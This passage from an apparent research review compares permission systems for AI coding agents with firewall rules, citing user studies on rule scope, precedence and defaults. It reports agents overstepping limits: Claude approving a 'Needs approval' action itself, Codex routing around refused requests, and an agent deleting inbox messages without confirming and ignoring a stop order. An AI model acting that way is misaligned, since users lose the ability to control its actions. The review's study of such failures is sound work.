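In the survey of 107 practitioners, 98.1% said they were more willing to grant read-only access, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent sensitive data. These preferences can conflict because Claude Code can by default read any file in the folder where the user starts it, including one that contains passwords. A user who holds both views needs a deny rule for the sensitive files. Because reading changes nothing, people can easily overlook that it can expose sensitive data.

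Some products let a model decide what a rule covers, which adds another source of scope errors. Yan also built a system in which a language model reads each tool's description and assigns the tool to categories such as "send" or "delete". Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, using 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category and stopped 4% of those that didn't. Someone who writes such a rule can therefore understand it correctly and still get the wrong result. The user study avoided this problem by assigning categories in advance.

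### Little evidence about precedence

Neither user study included a question about which of two conflicting rules takes precedence, so the third prediction is untested. Salerno and colleagues report no misunderstanding of this kind, but their interviews were about requests and oversight, not settings files.

There is some evidence that people get the method wrong. An unofficial guide, Claude CLI Mastery's *Permission Deep Dive*, states that when several levels of settings mention the same tool, the highest level always overrides the lower ones. Anthropic's documentation contradicts this for deny rules. A developer who followed the guide might deny a command in the personal settings for all projects, then allow it in the settings for one project, which the guide ranks higher. Claude Code would still block the command. As predicted, this error blocks an action the developer wants, and the developer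 would soon notice it.

The same permission rules can produce opposite results in different products. According to its *Permission Rules* documentation, CodeBuddy, another coding agent, checks trusted allow rules, including those in a user's own settings, directly after deny rules. Claude Code checks ask rules next. Suppose a developer allows `Bash(git *)` and adds an ask rule for `Bash(git push *)`, so that the agent has to check before it sends changes to colleagues. Claude Code would ask before pushing, but CodeBuddy's order implies that the allow rule would apply first and the agent would push without asking. A developer who moved from Claude Code to CodeBuddy with the same rules would lose the confirmation step and see no error message. A network engineer can make a similar mistake when moving between a first-match router and a deny-overrides server.

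The third prediction therefore holds only for conflicts between allow and deny rules. If a system also has "ask" rules, a user can be wrong about whether "ask" overrides "allow", and that mistake can let actions through.

### Defaults and differences between products

Yan's rule screen had no preselected option, so the study shows what people choose when a product forces a choice. Most users of real products start from the vendor's choice. According to Hyrax, Anthropic made auto mode the default for several paid plans in August 2026, while large companies and developers who use its models through other services still had to turn it on. Two developers with identical rule files can therefore get different results for any action the rules don't mention. By Anthropic's figures, switching to auto mode cuts the share of planted dangerous commands that get through from 86% to 11%. Most of that reduction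 goes to users who never open the settings.

In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer made much less difference because it could only refer actions to a person. It referred every overreach action, and participants knew that it referred only uncertain cases, but they still approved 46% of the overreach actions.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial products in May and June 2026. The products may have changed since:

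| Product | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | Users could not withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it to a session |
| ChatGPT (chat) | It asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve any in advance |
| ChatGPT (agent mode) | Users could not set any permissions for its remote browser |
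| Codex | It asked by default, and users could switch on automated review, but only for all tools at once |

In the first case, the permission was set to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user who wanted to be asked every time could not choose that. The label "Needs approval" misleads users who expect a prompt, as "Authenticated Users" misled owners of S3 buckets.

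The Cowork finding resembles the problem of leftover firewall rules. New sessions started without the old permissions, but old sessions stayed in the history and kept their permissions if the user reopened them. Proposed systems were often no better, since only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

These results support the fourth prediction in a broad sense, since a product's designers settle many questions before the user writes a rule. The results don't show how many users keep the default settings. Measuring that would take records from the vendors, and the closest data Anthropic has published are the approval rates.

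### Where the comparison with firewalls breaks down

Agents ask for permission while they work. When a firewall drops a packet, the user complains later to an administrator, who has to guess the cause. Claude Code shows the user the exact command, and a rule saved from the prompt covers only what the chosen option specified. This removes much of the trial and error that led administrators to grant too much access. It could make saved rules narrower than firewall rules usually are, but it could also increase the number of quick decisions. The first prediction may therefore be right about single approvals and wrong about saved rules. Neither user study examined saved rules over weeks of use.

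Agents also choose actions that nobody foresaw. An administrator can usually list the services a supplier needs, but a person who asks an agent to "wrap up the trip plans" can't list the steps it will take. Showing people the effective access and asking whether they meant it therefore works only for the examples the researcher thinks of. In Yan's study, the same participant answered a category's two example questions differently in 66 of 140 cases, and 53 of those ended as ask rules.

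Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended limits. The interviewee may have meant to rule out the whole approach, while the agent treated each refusal as applying to one action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users specify whether a refusal covers a single action or the whole approach.

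This weakens an assumption behind the third prediction. With firewalls and buckets, people find out that a rule blocks too much when someone can't work. If an agent is blocked by a mistaken deny rule but completes the task in another permitted way, nobody complains, and the rule's author never learns of the mistake.

Finally, many users instruct agents in ordinary language instead of writing permission rules. Developers put these instructions in text files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the agent reads when it starts. A study cited in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) found that, of eight ways to configure coding agents, developers in public code repositories used these files most. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites one study that found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files and another that classed about 4.4% of the instructions in 12,110 files for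 the Cursor editor as security-related.

These instructions influence what Claude tries to do, but Anthropic says they don't change what Claude Code allows. A developer who mistakes "never delete files" in CLAUDE.md for a deny rule has made an error with no close equivalent on a firewall, where every line in the rule list takes effect. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to.

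Public repositories would be a good place to count such mistakes. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) collected 6,145 agent configuration files from 10,008 repositories, a much larger sample than any audit of corporate firewalls. But like those audits, the files don't show what their authors wanted, and they normally leave out developers' personal settings, which stay on their own computers.

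Ordinary language has no fixed order of precedence, so no formula predicts whether an agent will follow an instruction in a file or a request that conflicts with it. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave the same 278-word rules file to four coding agents and set them tasks in small repositories. Where two of the file's rules conflicted with the tasks, three agents followed the task and one followed the rule, so a person writing rules couldn't rely on one agent's behavior to predict another's. With four agents and one file, the experiment can't show how often each outcome occurs. Dhuri also tried to test whether the file alone keeps agents from crossing a boundary, but couldn't tell because a script error left a separate gate that blocked forbidden requests switched on in every comparison.
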